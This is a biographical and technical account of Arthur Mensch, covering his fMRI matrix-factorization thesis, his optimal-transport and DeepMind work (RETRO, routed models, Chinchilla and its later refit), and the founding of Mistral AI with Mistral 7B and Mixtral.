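# Arthur Mensch: from École Polytechnique and Inria to DeepMind and Mistral AI

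## Education and doctoral research on brain scans, 2011–2018

Arthur Mensch (born 17 July 1992) is a French machine-learning researcher and the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds large language models, which are AI systems that process and generate text. He entered the engineering school École Polytechnique in 2011 and worked on a doctorate from 2015 to 2018. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher in mathematics at the École normale supérieure in Paris and nearly three years at the AI laboratory DeepMind. In 2023 he founded Mistral with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, and he has since become prominent in European debates about open AI models, regulation and dependence on American suppliers.

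Mensch's doctoral research was about how to find patterns in a collection of brain scans too large for existing methods to process in a reasonable time. It had little to do with language.

### Education

The year Mensch entered École Polytechnique comes from the school's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026), an account of a talk he gave to students there. He went on to Télécom Paris, a school of computing and telecommunications, and then to the master's programme in mathematics, vision and learning (MVA) at what is now ENS Paris-Saclay. Bertrand Thirion, who later supervised his thesis, had attended the same three institutions in the same order about fifteen years earlier, according to *Bertrand Thirion*, a profile by his university, Université Paris-Saclay. As a postdoctoral researcher, Thirion had also helped develop the idea of "decoding" brain activity, which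 means working out from a scan what a person was seeing or doing. Half of Mensch's thesis work is on decoding.

Mensch did his doctorate in Parietal, a team of the French computer-science institute Inria based at NeuroSpin, a brain-imaging centre in Saclay, south of Paris. Thirion supervised him with Gaël Varoquaux, also of Parietal, and Julien Mairal of Inria's Grenoble centre. Mensch's starting point was an earlier algorithm of Mairal's. The national register of French theses lists the thesis as number 2018SACLS300, dated 28 September 2018.

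In machine learning, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training means running the formula on many examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. A straight line through points on a chart is a model with two parameters. The models in Mensch's thesis had up to millions, and large language models have billions. Researchers test a model on examples they kept out of training, because a model with many parameters and few training examples can fit those examples perfectly and still fail on new ones.

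### Factorizing a two-terabyte matrix

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records brain activity as a series of three-dimensional images. Each image is a grid of small cubes, called voxels, each holding one number that reflects activity at that place. The main test case was the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of scans. It comprised 2,000 recordings of 1,200 images each, or 2.4 million images, with 200,000 voxels per image and about 2 terabytes of data in all. The field's existing tools could not handle data on this scale. In slides for a talk at Paris-Saclay, Thirion (2018) reproduced a plea from a researcher who wanted to analyse these scans but ran into memory problems with more than ten subjects.

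Set side by side as columns, the images form a table X with 200,000 rows and 2.4 million columns. Matrix factorization approximates such a table by the product of two much smaller ones:

X ≈ DA

The table D (the "dictionary") has one row per voxel and only k columns, each a pattern of activity across the brain. The table A holds k numbers for each image, giving the strength of each pattern. Each image thus becomes a weighted sum of the same few patterns. With k = 70, a value Mensch used for these data, D and A together hold about 182 million numbers, compared with 480 billion in X.

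Mensch, Mairal and colleagues (2016), in *Dictionary Learning for Massive Matrix Factorization*, stated the task as a minimization. Write xᵢ for the i-th image and αᵢ for its k strengths, also known as its code. The aim is to choose D and the codes so as to minimize

Σᵢ ( ½‖xᵢ − Dαᵢ‖² + λ‖αᵢ‖² )

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second, whose weight λ the researcher sets, keeps the codes from growing large. There is one constraint: in each column of D, the absolute values of the entries may add up to at most 1. This constraint is what makes the result readable. It acts as a fixed budget, and spending part of the budget on a voxel that barely improves the fit wastes it, so the solution leaves most entries at exactly zero. A column with mostly zeros is "sparse". Its few non-zero entries mark voxels that tend to be active together, and since each row of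 D still stands for a known place in the brain, a neuroscientist can draw the column on an image of the brain and read it as a map of a region or a network.

The textbook method fixes D to find the best A, then fixes A to find the best D, and repeats. Each round goes through all of X, and finding a good dictionary can take hundreds of rounds. Mairal and three co-authors had published a faster "online" method in 2010 that reads X one column at a time. It uses the current dictionary to compute a code for that column's image, then adjusts the dictionary to best reconstruct all the images read so far from the codes computed when each was read.

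The computer keeps two running summaries instead of storing every past image. One, C, averages the products of the codes with themselves and has only k × k entries. The other, B, averages the products of images and codes and is as large as the dictionary, D. The computer then changes D in the direction B − DC. The old codes are slightly out of date because the dictionary has changed since they were computed, and recomputing them could only improve the fit. The summarized error is therefore an upper bound on the true error, and lowering the bound lowers the true error too.

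The online method copes with any number of columns. It does not cope so well with long ones, because every step still touches all 200,000 voxels. Mensch's contribution was to read only a random part of each column as well. One step of the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw an image at random, together with a random subset of its voxels, and load only those from disk. With one row in twelve, that is about 17,000 voxels.
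2. Find the k strengths that best reproduce the visible voxels from the matching rows of the current dictionary.
3. Update the summaries. C is tiny and changes as before. In B only the visible rows change, and a counter for each row keeps track of how often it has come up, so that its average stays correct.
4. Use the summaries to improve the visible rows of D, one column after another. The other rows stay frozen, and the visible entries shrink if the column would otherwise exceed its budget.

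In practice, the program handled images in batches of 40. The computation needed for each step now depends on the size of the subset instead of the size of the image, and the load on the disk falls in the same proportion.

Discarding eleven-twelfths of an image does little harm because the second step still has some 17,000 measurements from which to estimate a few dozen unknowns, and neighbouring voxels carry nearly the same signal. This argument would fail if k, the number of unknowns, were close to the number of visible voxels, or if the rows had little in common. Compressing every image by random mixing before the analysis, a more familiar technique, would also have saved time, but the rows of the compressed table would no longer correspond to places in the brain, and the maps would have been lost.

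Mensch and colleagues compared the new algorithm with Mairal's original on the Human Connectome Project data, at two settings of λ. The original took about 30 hours at one setting and 100 at the other, while the new version, using one row in twelve, took about 3 and 10. When the new version used at least one row in eight, its maps were as sparse as the original's and its error on scans outside the training data was the same. At one row in twelve, with strong regularization (a high λ), the maps were around 5% sparser, a side effect of the shortcut in the fourth step. Running the new method on half the scans also gave cleaner maps than running the original on a twentieth of them, which took a similar time.

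The second test used film ratings instead of brain scans. A table of film ratings has a row for each film and a column for each viewer, and most entries are missing because viewers don't rate every film. A recommender system predicts what a viewer will like by filling in the missing ratings. The algorithm already worked from partial columns, so it needed no change for this task, as the missing entries were just left out of the visible subset. The test compared it with coordinate descent, which adjusts a few parameters at a time while holding the rest fixed.

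| Ratings | Coordinate descent | Mensch's method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 1 million | 6 s | 8 s | 0.75× |
| MovieLens, 10 million | 223 s | 60 s | 3.7× |
| Netflix, 140 million | 1,714 s | 256 s | 6.8× |

The new method had marginally lower prediction errors on all three sets. It was slower on the smallest set, and faster only when the data were large enough for it to converge in a few passes. Its advantage also depends on which method it is compared with. Mensch and colleagues chose the fastest of several public programs but left out stochastic gradient descent, another common method, which they acknowledged can do slightly better in a single run after laborious tuning.

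### A proof of convergence

The 2016 algorithm worked in the experiments, but nobody had proved that it always would. The weak point was the second step, because an image's code depends on which voxels are visible. When the algorithm processes the same image again with a different subset of voxels, the code jumps. These jumps do not die out, so the dictionary can approach a good solution and then keep fluctuating around it.

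Mensch, Mairal and colleagues (2017) fixed this in *Stochastic Subsampling for Factorizing Huge Matrices*. Their program averages the quantities used to compute each image's code over all the subsets it has drawn for that image, rather than using the current subset alone. Over many passes, the average approaches what the full image would have given. This method needs extra storage, but they offered a second variant that needs less. At high rates of subsampling, the averaged version also converged faster than the 2016 one.

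With this change they could prove that, under mild assumptions, the error converges with probability one and every dictionary the process can settle on is a stationary point, one from which no small change brings an immediate improvement. The problem is non-convex, so it can have many such points of differing quality, and the theorem does not show that the algorithm finds the best one or how long convergence takes. It does show that the subsampled algorithm has the same guarantee as the slower one it replaces. The proof covers a wider family of algorithms that minimize an upper bound step by step, and shows that both the bound and its minimization may be inexact, provided the errors in the bound fade fast enough and each step makes enough progress. It also justified a shortcut in Mairal's 2010 method that researchers had been using without proof.

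The follow-up also used a new kind of data, from a hyperspectral camera. These cameras are common in remote sensing and record hundreds of colour bands per pixel, where an ordinary camera records three. Mensch and colleagues cut two million small patches, 103 gigabytes in all, from a single image with 224 bands. This time the dictionary was dense rather than sparse, and each patch used only about 3% of the dictionary's 256 patterns. Computing time fell from 1 hour 16 minutes to 11 minutes, and from 2 hours 30 minutes to 43 minutes in a variant that allowed no negative numbers.

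On the Human Connectome Project data, the original algorithm now took 3 hours 50 minutes and the subsampled one took 17 minutes, about thirteen times faster. These times are not comparable with those from 2016, because timing now stopped once the error came within 1% of its final value. That tolerance favours the subsampled algorithm. When Mensch and colleagues required 0.01% instead, the speed-up on the same data fell to 3.4 times. They considered 1% enough for practical work, which seems fair for maps that a person will inspect by eye. Where higher precision matters, they suggested reading more rows per image towards the end of a run.

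### Learning from many brain studies at once

The maps were a means to improve decoding, which is predicting from a brain image which condition produced it, such as looking at faces, doing sums or pressing buttons. A standard classifier has one parameter per voxel for each condition, which makes about 4 million for the 23 conditions of the Human Connectome Project. That is too many for most studies, which have fewer than a hundred subjects and at most a few thousand images.

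Pooling studies is the obvious remedy, but different laboratories ask different questions, and no agreed list of mental processes exists onto which one could translate all their conditions. Mensch, Mairal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Neural Representations of Human Cognition across Many fMRI Studies*, a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, found a way to pool the data without any translation. Their model has three layers, each of which does no more than multiply its input by a table of numbers:

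- The first layer reduces a brain image of some 200,000 voxels to 592 numbers, its strengths on three sets of brain maps (16, 64 and 512 of them). The maps come from scans of people at rest, by way of the factorization algorithm above.
- The second reduces the 592 numbers to 100. All studies share this layer.
- The third turns the 100 numbers into a probability for each condition, and every study has its own.

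Three linear layers in a row are mathematically equivalent to one, so the extra layers help only by restricting what the model can represent. The standard classifier would need 6 million parameters for a study with 30 conditions. This model needs about 3,000 parameters specific to that study, and the rest are in layers trained partly on data from other studies. Small studies stand to gain the most, because a study with ten volunteers could never estimate the shared layer from its own data.

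Training took an equal number of images from each study in turn, so that the largest could not dominate. At each step, the program also set a random three-quarters of the 100 shared numbers to zero. This technique, called dropout, kept the model from reserving a few of those numbers for any one study.

The team tested the model on four public studies, with the large Human Connectome Project dataset as a source of additional data. They held back half the subjects of each study and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. Accuracy rose by 1.3% to 13.4% compared with a standard classifier. On three of the four studies, adding the second layer with dropout raised accuracy by 3% to 7%, even when the model trained on that study alone. Sharing data across studies then added only 1.1% to 1.6%, except on LA5c, where it made the results worse. Mensch and colleagues attributed this to LA5c's tasks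 having little in common with those of the other studies.

Pooling helped most when data were scarce. With only five subjects to train on, it raised accuracy by 13% on the Archi study, 8% on Brainomics and 6% on CamCan. This was the more useful result because groups of around ten people were still very common in brain imaging.

Five studies are a narrow base for a claim about human cognition in general. After the thesis, Mensch, Mairal and colleagues published a fuller version, *Extracting representations of cognition across neuroimaging studies improves brain decoding* (2021), which extended the approach to 35 studies with 545 distinct experimental contrasts. Accuracy improved in 28 of them, and the average gain across all 35 was 5.8%. It fell slightly in two of the largest, the Human Connectome Project and, again, LA5c, but when the team limited the larger studies to 15 subjects each, accuracy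 improved in every one of them. The team also tried non-linear layers, which underlie deep learning's success on photographs and text, but found no benefit because brain images were too few and too noisy for the added flexibility to help.

### Brain atlases and a remark to students

The factorization algorithm has been used for longer in neuroscience. In *Fine-grain atlases of functional modes for fMRI analysis* (2020), Dadi, Varoquaux and colleagues, with Mensch as last author, ran it on 3 million images from 27 studies, 2.4 terabytes in all, to produce a set of brain atlases called DiFuMo, with 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 regions. An atlas lets a researcher replace the 200,000 voxel values of an image with a few hundred regional ones. Most earlier atlases cut the brain into blocks with hard borders, whereas the DiFuMo regions fade at the edges and can overlap a little, because they are the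 sparse columns of a dictionary. In tests that included decoding and predicting individual traits, Dadi and colleagues found that analyses on the finest atlases did about as well as analyses of every voxel, with much less computation.

Other groups used the atlases. *Functional gradients in the human lateral prefrontal cortex* used the 1,024-region version to keep its computations manageable, and *Continuous evaluation of denoising strategies in resting-state fMRI connectivity* compared ways of cleaning up scans using four atlases, including DiFuMo. In *Cytoarchitecture, intersubject variability, and 3D mapping of four new areas*, a third group matched brain areas they had identified under the microscope to individual DiFuMo regions.

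Speaking to students at Polytechnique in January 2026, Mensch, by then head of Mistral, advised would-be founders to write a thesis because it teaches a person to persevere and see a project through. École Polytechnique quoted Mensch as saying that being an entrepreneur is "generally 90% struggle and 10% success", and that not succeeding is something "you learn very well in a thesis".

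## Postdoctoral work at ENS and research at DeepMind, 2018–2023

After his two postdoctoral years at the École normale supérieure (ENS), Mensch joined the Paris office of Google's DeepMind in late 2020. In McKinsey's interview *Creating a European AI unicorn*, he attributed his move into generative AI to "typical research serendipity". He told McKinsey that he stayed at DeepMind for two and a half years. Other profiles give nearly three years, and a speaker biography from the start-up conference Slush gives only the years 2020 to 2023. Two and a half years is the better figure, since he left in May 2023.

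### Optimal transport and games

At ENS, Mensch worked with the mathematician Gabriel Peyré on optimal transport. This is a way to measure how different two distributions are by the least effort it takes to turn one into the other, like reshaping one pile of sand into another when moving a grain further costs more. Machine-learning researchers use such distances to compare, for example, the images a model generates with real ones. With a small extra term that makes the problem easier to solve, the distance between distributions α and β is

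W(α, β) = min over π of ( ∫ C(x, y) dπ(x, y) + ε KL(π | α⊗β) )

where C(x, y) is the cost of moving one unit from x to y, and π is a plan stating how much goes from each place to each other place. The KL term penalizes plans that depart far from spreading everything proportionally, and ε sets its weight.

The usual method, Sinkhorn's algorithm, draws n points from each distribution, fills a table with the n² transport costs between them, and rescales rows and columns until the totals match. The result is the distance between the two samples, which only approximates the distance between the distributions. Averaging the results of many small samples does not help enough, because they are all biased in the same direction.

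*Online Sinkhorn* (Mensch and Peyré, 2020) instead uses new points as they arrive. Two functions, one for each distribution, describe the solution, and each function determines the other. At every step, the algorithm draws new points, uses the current estimate of each function to re-estimate the other, and averages the new estimates with the old ones. Without this averaging, the estimates would never stop fluctuating. Mensch had earlier used averaging to solve the same problem when processing random subsets of brain images. Mensch and Peyré proved that the averaged estimates converge with probability one, with an error that eventually shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n. However, memory use grows with the number of points seen, and computation grows with the square of that number. If the batches of new points stay the same size, the estimates converge only approximately.

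Mensch also spent several months at New York University working on games with Joan Bruna. *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (2020) deals with games in which one player's loss is the other's gain and both choose from a continuous range of strategies. Such a game may have no stable pair of single strategies, but under mild conditions it has a stable pair of random mixtures of strategies, so one can look for an equilibrium between two distributions.

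### RETRO: looking passages up

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating. Its error, or loss, is low when it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in the actual text.

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters. To hold more facts it needs more parameters, which normally increase the computation needed to process each token. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) gave a model access to a database so that it could draw on more facts without needing more parameters. Mensch is the second of 28 authors.

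Their model, RETRO, works on text in chunks of 64 tokens. When a chunk is complete, BERT, an older language model, converts it into a list of numbers, and passages with similar content get similar lists. The program then finds the stored passages whose lists are closest and fetches each one along with the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document. Extra layers in RETRO combine these passages with the text so far to predict the next chunk. During training, the search skipped passages from the same document as the current text, since they would have revealed the text RETRO had to predict.

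At test time the database held 1.75 trillion tokens, and a search took about 10 milliseconds. Storing chunks instead of single tokens made this scale practical. An earlier method that stored numbers for every token needed 15 terabytes for the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, whereas RETRO needed 215 gigabytes. Because BERT's parameters stayed fixed, the team could find the matches for all the training text in advance.

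With 7.5 billion parameters, RETRO predicted text better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and DeepMind's own Gopher (280 billion) on most test sets of the Pile, a varied collection of English text. Retrieval improved predictions about as much as a tenfold increase in model size, and the benefit held steady for models from 150 million to 7 billion parameters. Retrieval did not help with mathematics problems or chat logs, probably because the retrieved passages were of little use. On a set of factual questions, RETRO answered 45.5% correctly, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval, but the best specialized systems exceeded 50%.

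The comparison with larger models makes RETRO look somewhat better than it should, because parameter counts leave out the database, whose index took up 93 terabytes. A model that can search its training data also gains more when test passages appear in it. Borgeaud and colleagues checked for this by scoring only chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their closest match. RETRO still did better than the model without retrieval, so copying explains only part of its advantage.

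### Routed models

Another way to add parameters without adding much computation is to use only some of them for each token. Models that do this are called mixtures of experts, or routed models. They are built from layers, and a routed layer has E versions of its parameters, called experts. A small component, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the one with the highest score. With 64 experts, the layer has 64 times as many parameters but does about the same amount of arithmetic. A model without routing is called "dense".

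*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark et al., 2022) measured how much this helps. Mensch shares first authorship with Aidan Clark, Diego de las Casas and Aurelia Guy. The team trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per layer and compared three kinds of router. One learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct predictions. Another assigned each token by a fixed rule. The third, which performed best, used Sinkhorn's algorithm to spread tokens evenly across experts. The choice of algorithm fits Mensch's work at ENS, but it may not have been his idea.

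The team then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data or its compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that the loss of dense models falls predictably as they grow. For routed models the formula is, in its simpler form,

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

where L is the loss and N the number of parameters each token passes through. The full version also adjusts E to allow for overhead with few experts and saturation with many. For the Sinkhorn router, a is −0.082, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009, with logarithms to base 10.

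The term with c reflects the main finding, that adding experts helps less as models grow. The benefit depends on b + c log N, which is negative for small models and approaches zero as N grows. Doubling the number of experts lowers the loss by about 3.3% at 5 million parameters, but by only about 1.8% at 1.3 billion. A routed model with 5 million parameters per token and 128 experts matched a dense model of 55 million. By the same formula, the benefit vanishes near 10¹² parameters. The team's more precise figure was 937 billion for the Sinkhorn router, and about 85 billion for the other two.

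These limits apply only to training on 130 billion tokens, the amount the team used for every model. Clark and colleagues expected the cutoff to rise with more training text. They recommended routing for any model up to 1.3 billion parameters. That turned out to be cautious, and Mistral later used routing in its much larger Mixtral models.

### Chinchilla: how large a model should be

The fixed amount of text was a weakness of earlier work on dense models too, and Mensch's best-known paper is about it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a given budget between a larger model and more training text. The budget is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, it is roughly

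C ≈ 6ND

because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters costs twice as much again. Doubling the model therefore means halving the text if the budget stays the same.

Kaplan's team had concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into making the model larger. For ten times the compute, they advised a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and by early 2022 the largest dense model had 530 billion parameters, while most large models were still trained on about 300 billion tokens.

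Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training data.

In the first method, the team trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each. For each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and number of tokens. The best model size and the best number of tokens each grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.50.

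For the second approach, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. For each budget, the final loss plotted against model size forms a valley, with the best size at the bottom. Loss is higher to the left because smaller models can't learn as much from their text, and higher to the right because the budget doesn't cover enough text for larger models. From these results, they estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.49, and the amount of training data as compute to the power of 0.51.

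The third method fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E (no longer the number of experts) is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The best division of compute comes from substituting D = C/(6N) and finding the N that minimizes the loss. At that N, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). The estimated exponents were 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D.

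All three methods indicated that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model should be roughly three times as large and train on roughly three times as much text. The second method gave similar results on two other datasets, one of web pages and one of code.

The team attributed its disagreement with Kaplan partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters and which shrinks over a run. Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for all runs and measured the loss partway through, when the rate was still high. The loss at that point is worse than in a run planned to end there, so short training looked less effective than it is. Kaplan's models were also mostly much smaller.

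### Gopher against Chinchilla

The three methods gave a best model size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for the compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher. The team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model at the upper end of that range.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
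| Compute by the 6ND rule | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

The formula adds 0.05 to Gopher's predicted loss for its limited size and 0.25 for its limited data. For Chinchilla, it adds 0.08 and 0.16. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the predicted loss by 0.03, but its additional data lowers it by 0.09, so the total falls from 1.99 to 1.94.

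Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average MMLU score beat GPT-3's 43.9% and the 63.4% that forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so it took much less compute to run. Its unprompted text contained about as much toxic language as Gopher's.

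The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla used a newer training algorithm and stored its parameters more precisely, and these two changes together improved results in a smaller test. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only two large runs to compare, and none at intermediate sizes. Still, the gains were large and consistent enough across many tasks that it is hard to doubt that Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

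The paper marks Mensch, Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and Laurent Sifre as equal contributors among 22 authors, and its description of the model lists the same four as contacts. It is fair to call Mensch one of the main authors, but not to credit him alone with the law or with any one of the methods. He had a smaller part in Gopher. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, lists him among its many authors but credits six other people with designing the model and its training.

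DeepMind built on Chinchilla without releasing it. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) added new layers to Chinchilla models so that they could answer questions about images and video. With only 32 examples per task, the largest version beat the best specially trained systems on 6 of 16 tasks. Mensch is in the second of the paper's two groups of equal contributors.

### The replication and the rule today

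The third method contained a mistake. Its fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio the team had used for Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI investigated the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Without the original data, they recovered 240 data points from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the colour.

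When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

which implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. The published fit was also implausibly certain. It gave the power for size as between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

One cause was that the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone raises the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. The other was that the program searching for the best fit stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. Besiroglu and colleagues report that Borgeaud confirmed this second cause after they published their first version. The correction strengthened the paper's practical advice by removing the one result that did not fit, but it also shrank the predicted difference between Gopher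 and Chinchilla from about 0.06 to 0.03.

The figure of 20 is less certain for larger compute budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues found that at 10²⁶ operations and above, anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with the data. They also cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the text is better.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the paper's guidance, but other later work has found fault with its mathematics. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in how the second method locates the bottom of each valley. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which size and data interact instead of contributing separate penalties. In one set of tests, its error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third of the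 Chinchilla formula's, although the two formulas' errors were nearly equal for predictions furthest beyond the data.

Developers now often depart from the rule on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, which excludes the compute needed to run the model afterwards. By the refitted formula, a model half Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss after about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute, but it would then use half as much compute per token. For a model with many users, the savings would outweigh the extra training compute. Mistral also began with a small model that was cheap to run, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B.

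## Founding and leading Mistral AI, 2023–2026

Mensch left DeepMind to run Mistral AI, which he had founded in Paris with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix on 28 April 2023. The three had known each other for about ten years. They met as students at École Polytechnique and the École normale supérieure (ENS), according to *Building With Mistral* (2023), a post by Lightspeed, the venture capital firm that led their first funding round. Lample had entered Polytechnique in the same year as Mensch, and Lacroix had studied at ENS. Both then went to Meta, where Lample led the development of the Llama language models and Lacroix was the technical lead.

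In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, an early 2024 interview with the investor Elad Gil, Mensch said that the three founders had long wanted to start a company and were waiting for the right moment. That moment came when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They believed they could hire a strong team from the first day and catch up quickly. Mensch also wanted to find out whether a company could pay for its own research by selling AI, since most large research laboratories depended on the profits of a cloud business. He told students at École Polytechnique that the founders chose France partly because they did not share a belief, fashionable in the western United States, that generative AI can solve all the world's problems.

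Mensch became chief executive, Lample chief scientist and Lacroix chief technology officer. The founding team also included Jean-Charles Samuelian and Charles Gorintin, who ran the French health insurer Alan, and Cédric O, a former secretary of state for digital affairs. Mensch had expected to still be writing code after a year, but he had stopped by the time of Gil's interview.

### The pitch to investors

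The founders set out their plan for Mistral in a seven-page strategic memo. They argued that only a few small teams knew how to train large language models, and that this shortage kept competitors out. They therefore expected most of the value in the new market to go to the companies that built the models, and less to the many start-ups building products on top of them. All the major model builders were American.

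Mistral's founders proposed to compete by being more open. OpenAI's customers had to send their data to a model they could not inspect, and got back only its output. Mistral would give customers the weights, so they could run a model on their own machines and connect it to other systems. The memo's example was Flamingo, which DeepMind had built by adding layers inside Chinchilla. Mistral would release some models for anyone to use, while "keeping the strongest and most specialised models reserved for negotiated access".

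The technical plan drew heavily on Mensch's research at DeepMind. It called for small models that offered high quality for their cost, mixtures of experts, and models that retrieve text from a database. The founders promised to beat the version of ChatGPT then in general use "by a large margin" by the end of 2023. They expected to need another 200 million in the third quarter of 2024 to train models better than GPT-4, OpenAI's best. They also described Mensch as lead author of Chinchilla, RETRO and Flamingo, which is fair for Chinchilla and RETRO but overstates his role in Flamingo.

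Four weeks after its founding, Mistral had raised €105 million. It was the largest seed round (a company's first sale of shares to outside investors) ever recorded in Europe, Fortune (2023) reported, although Mistral had no product and its employees had started only days before. Besides Lightspeed, the investors listed in SiliconANGLE's *Generating mania* include former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the French businessmen Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé. In *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*, Smith and Lewin (2023) reported that some people welcomed a European rival to OpenAI, while others were reminded of the large sums investors had recently put into grocery-delivery start-ups. One of Mistral's investors told them that a key reason for backing the company was that few people had the founders' experience.

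### Mistral 7B and Mixtral

The company's first model, Mistral 7B, took about four months. Mensch told Gil that the team chose its size because many developers were building on the smallest Llama model, which had 7 billion parameters, but it was not good enough for much of what they wanted. Mistral built its software and training data from scratch and trained a better model of the same size on about 500 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. It released the weights on 27 September 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

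In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) described two features that reduce the computation and memory the model needs. Both concern attention, the step in which a model uses earlier tokens to process the current one. In ordinary attention, each token draws on all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. In Mistral 7B, each token draws on no more than 4,096 others. Information can still travel further because each of the model's 32 layers can pass it on by another 4,096 tokens, which gives a theoretical reach of about 131,000. The limit also caps the memory needed to store intermediate results for earlier tokens. On a text of 32,000 tokens, these take up an eighth of the memory they otherwise would. Each layer performs attention in 32 different ways at once, and the second feature reduces storage further by having groups of four share one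 set of stored results.

In the team's own tests, Mistral 7B beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark, and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 1 in mathematics, code and reasoning. It scored 52.2% on school mathematics problems, compared with 34.3% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. On a test of general knowledge, it scored only slightly higher (69.9% against 69.6%), probably because a small model can store fewer facts. Jiang and colleagues estimated that Mistral 7B performed as well on reasoning as a Llama 2 model more than three times its size, but only as well on knowledge as one 1.9 times its size.

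"Mistral 7B" concluded that scaling laws should also account for the compute needed to run a model, which Chinchilla's law leaves out. The paper does not give the amount of training text, so it is unknown how far the team went beyond Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter.

Mixtral 8x7B followed in December 2023 and put routing to commercial use. Its designers included Diego de las Casas, who had shared first authorship with Mensch on DeepMind's study of routed models. As Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, explained, each layer has eight experts, and the router sends each token to two of them instead of one. The layer's output is

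y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)

where x is the layer's input for that token, E₁(x) and E₂(x) are the outputs of the chosen experts, and g₁ and g₂ are weights that the router derives from their scores and that add up to 1. The name suggests 56 billion parameters, but the experts replace only one part of each layer and share the rest. The model therefore has 47 billion in total, of which 13 billion are active for any one token.

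Mistral compared Mixtral with the largest Llama 2 and with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the free version of ChatGPT:

| | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.9% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 49.8% | 52.2% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.6% | 57.1% | 58.4% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 83.2% | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | 6.86 | 8.32 | 8.30 |

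Mixtral did this with less than a fifth of Llama's active parameters. This saves computation but not memory, because a machine has to hold all 47 billion parameters even though it uses only 13 billion at a time. On a public leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers, Mixtral was rated 1121, just above GPT-3.5's best of 1117 and far below GPT-4 Turbo's 1243. The founders had thus matched ChatGPT's free model by their deadline, but had beaten it "by a large margin" only in programming.

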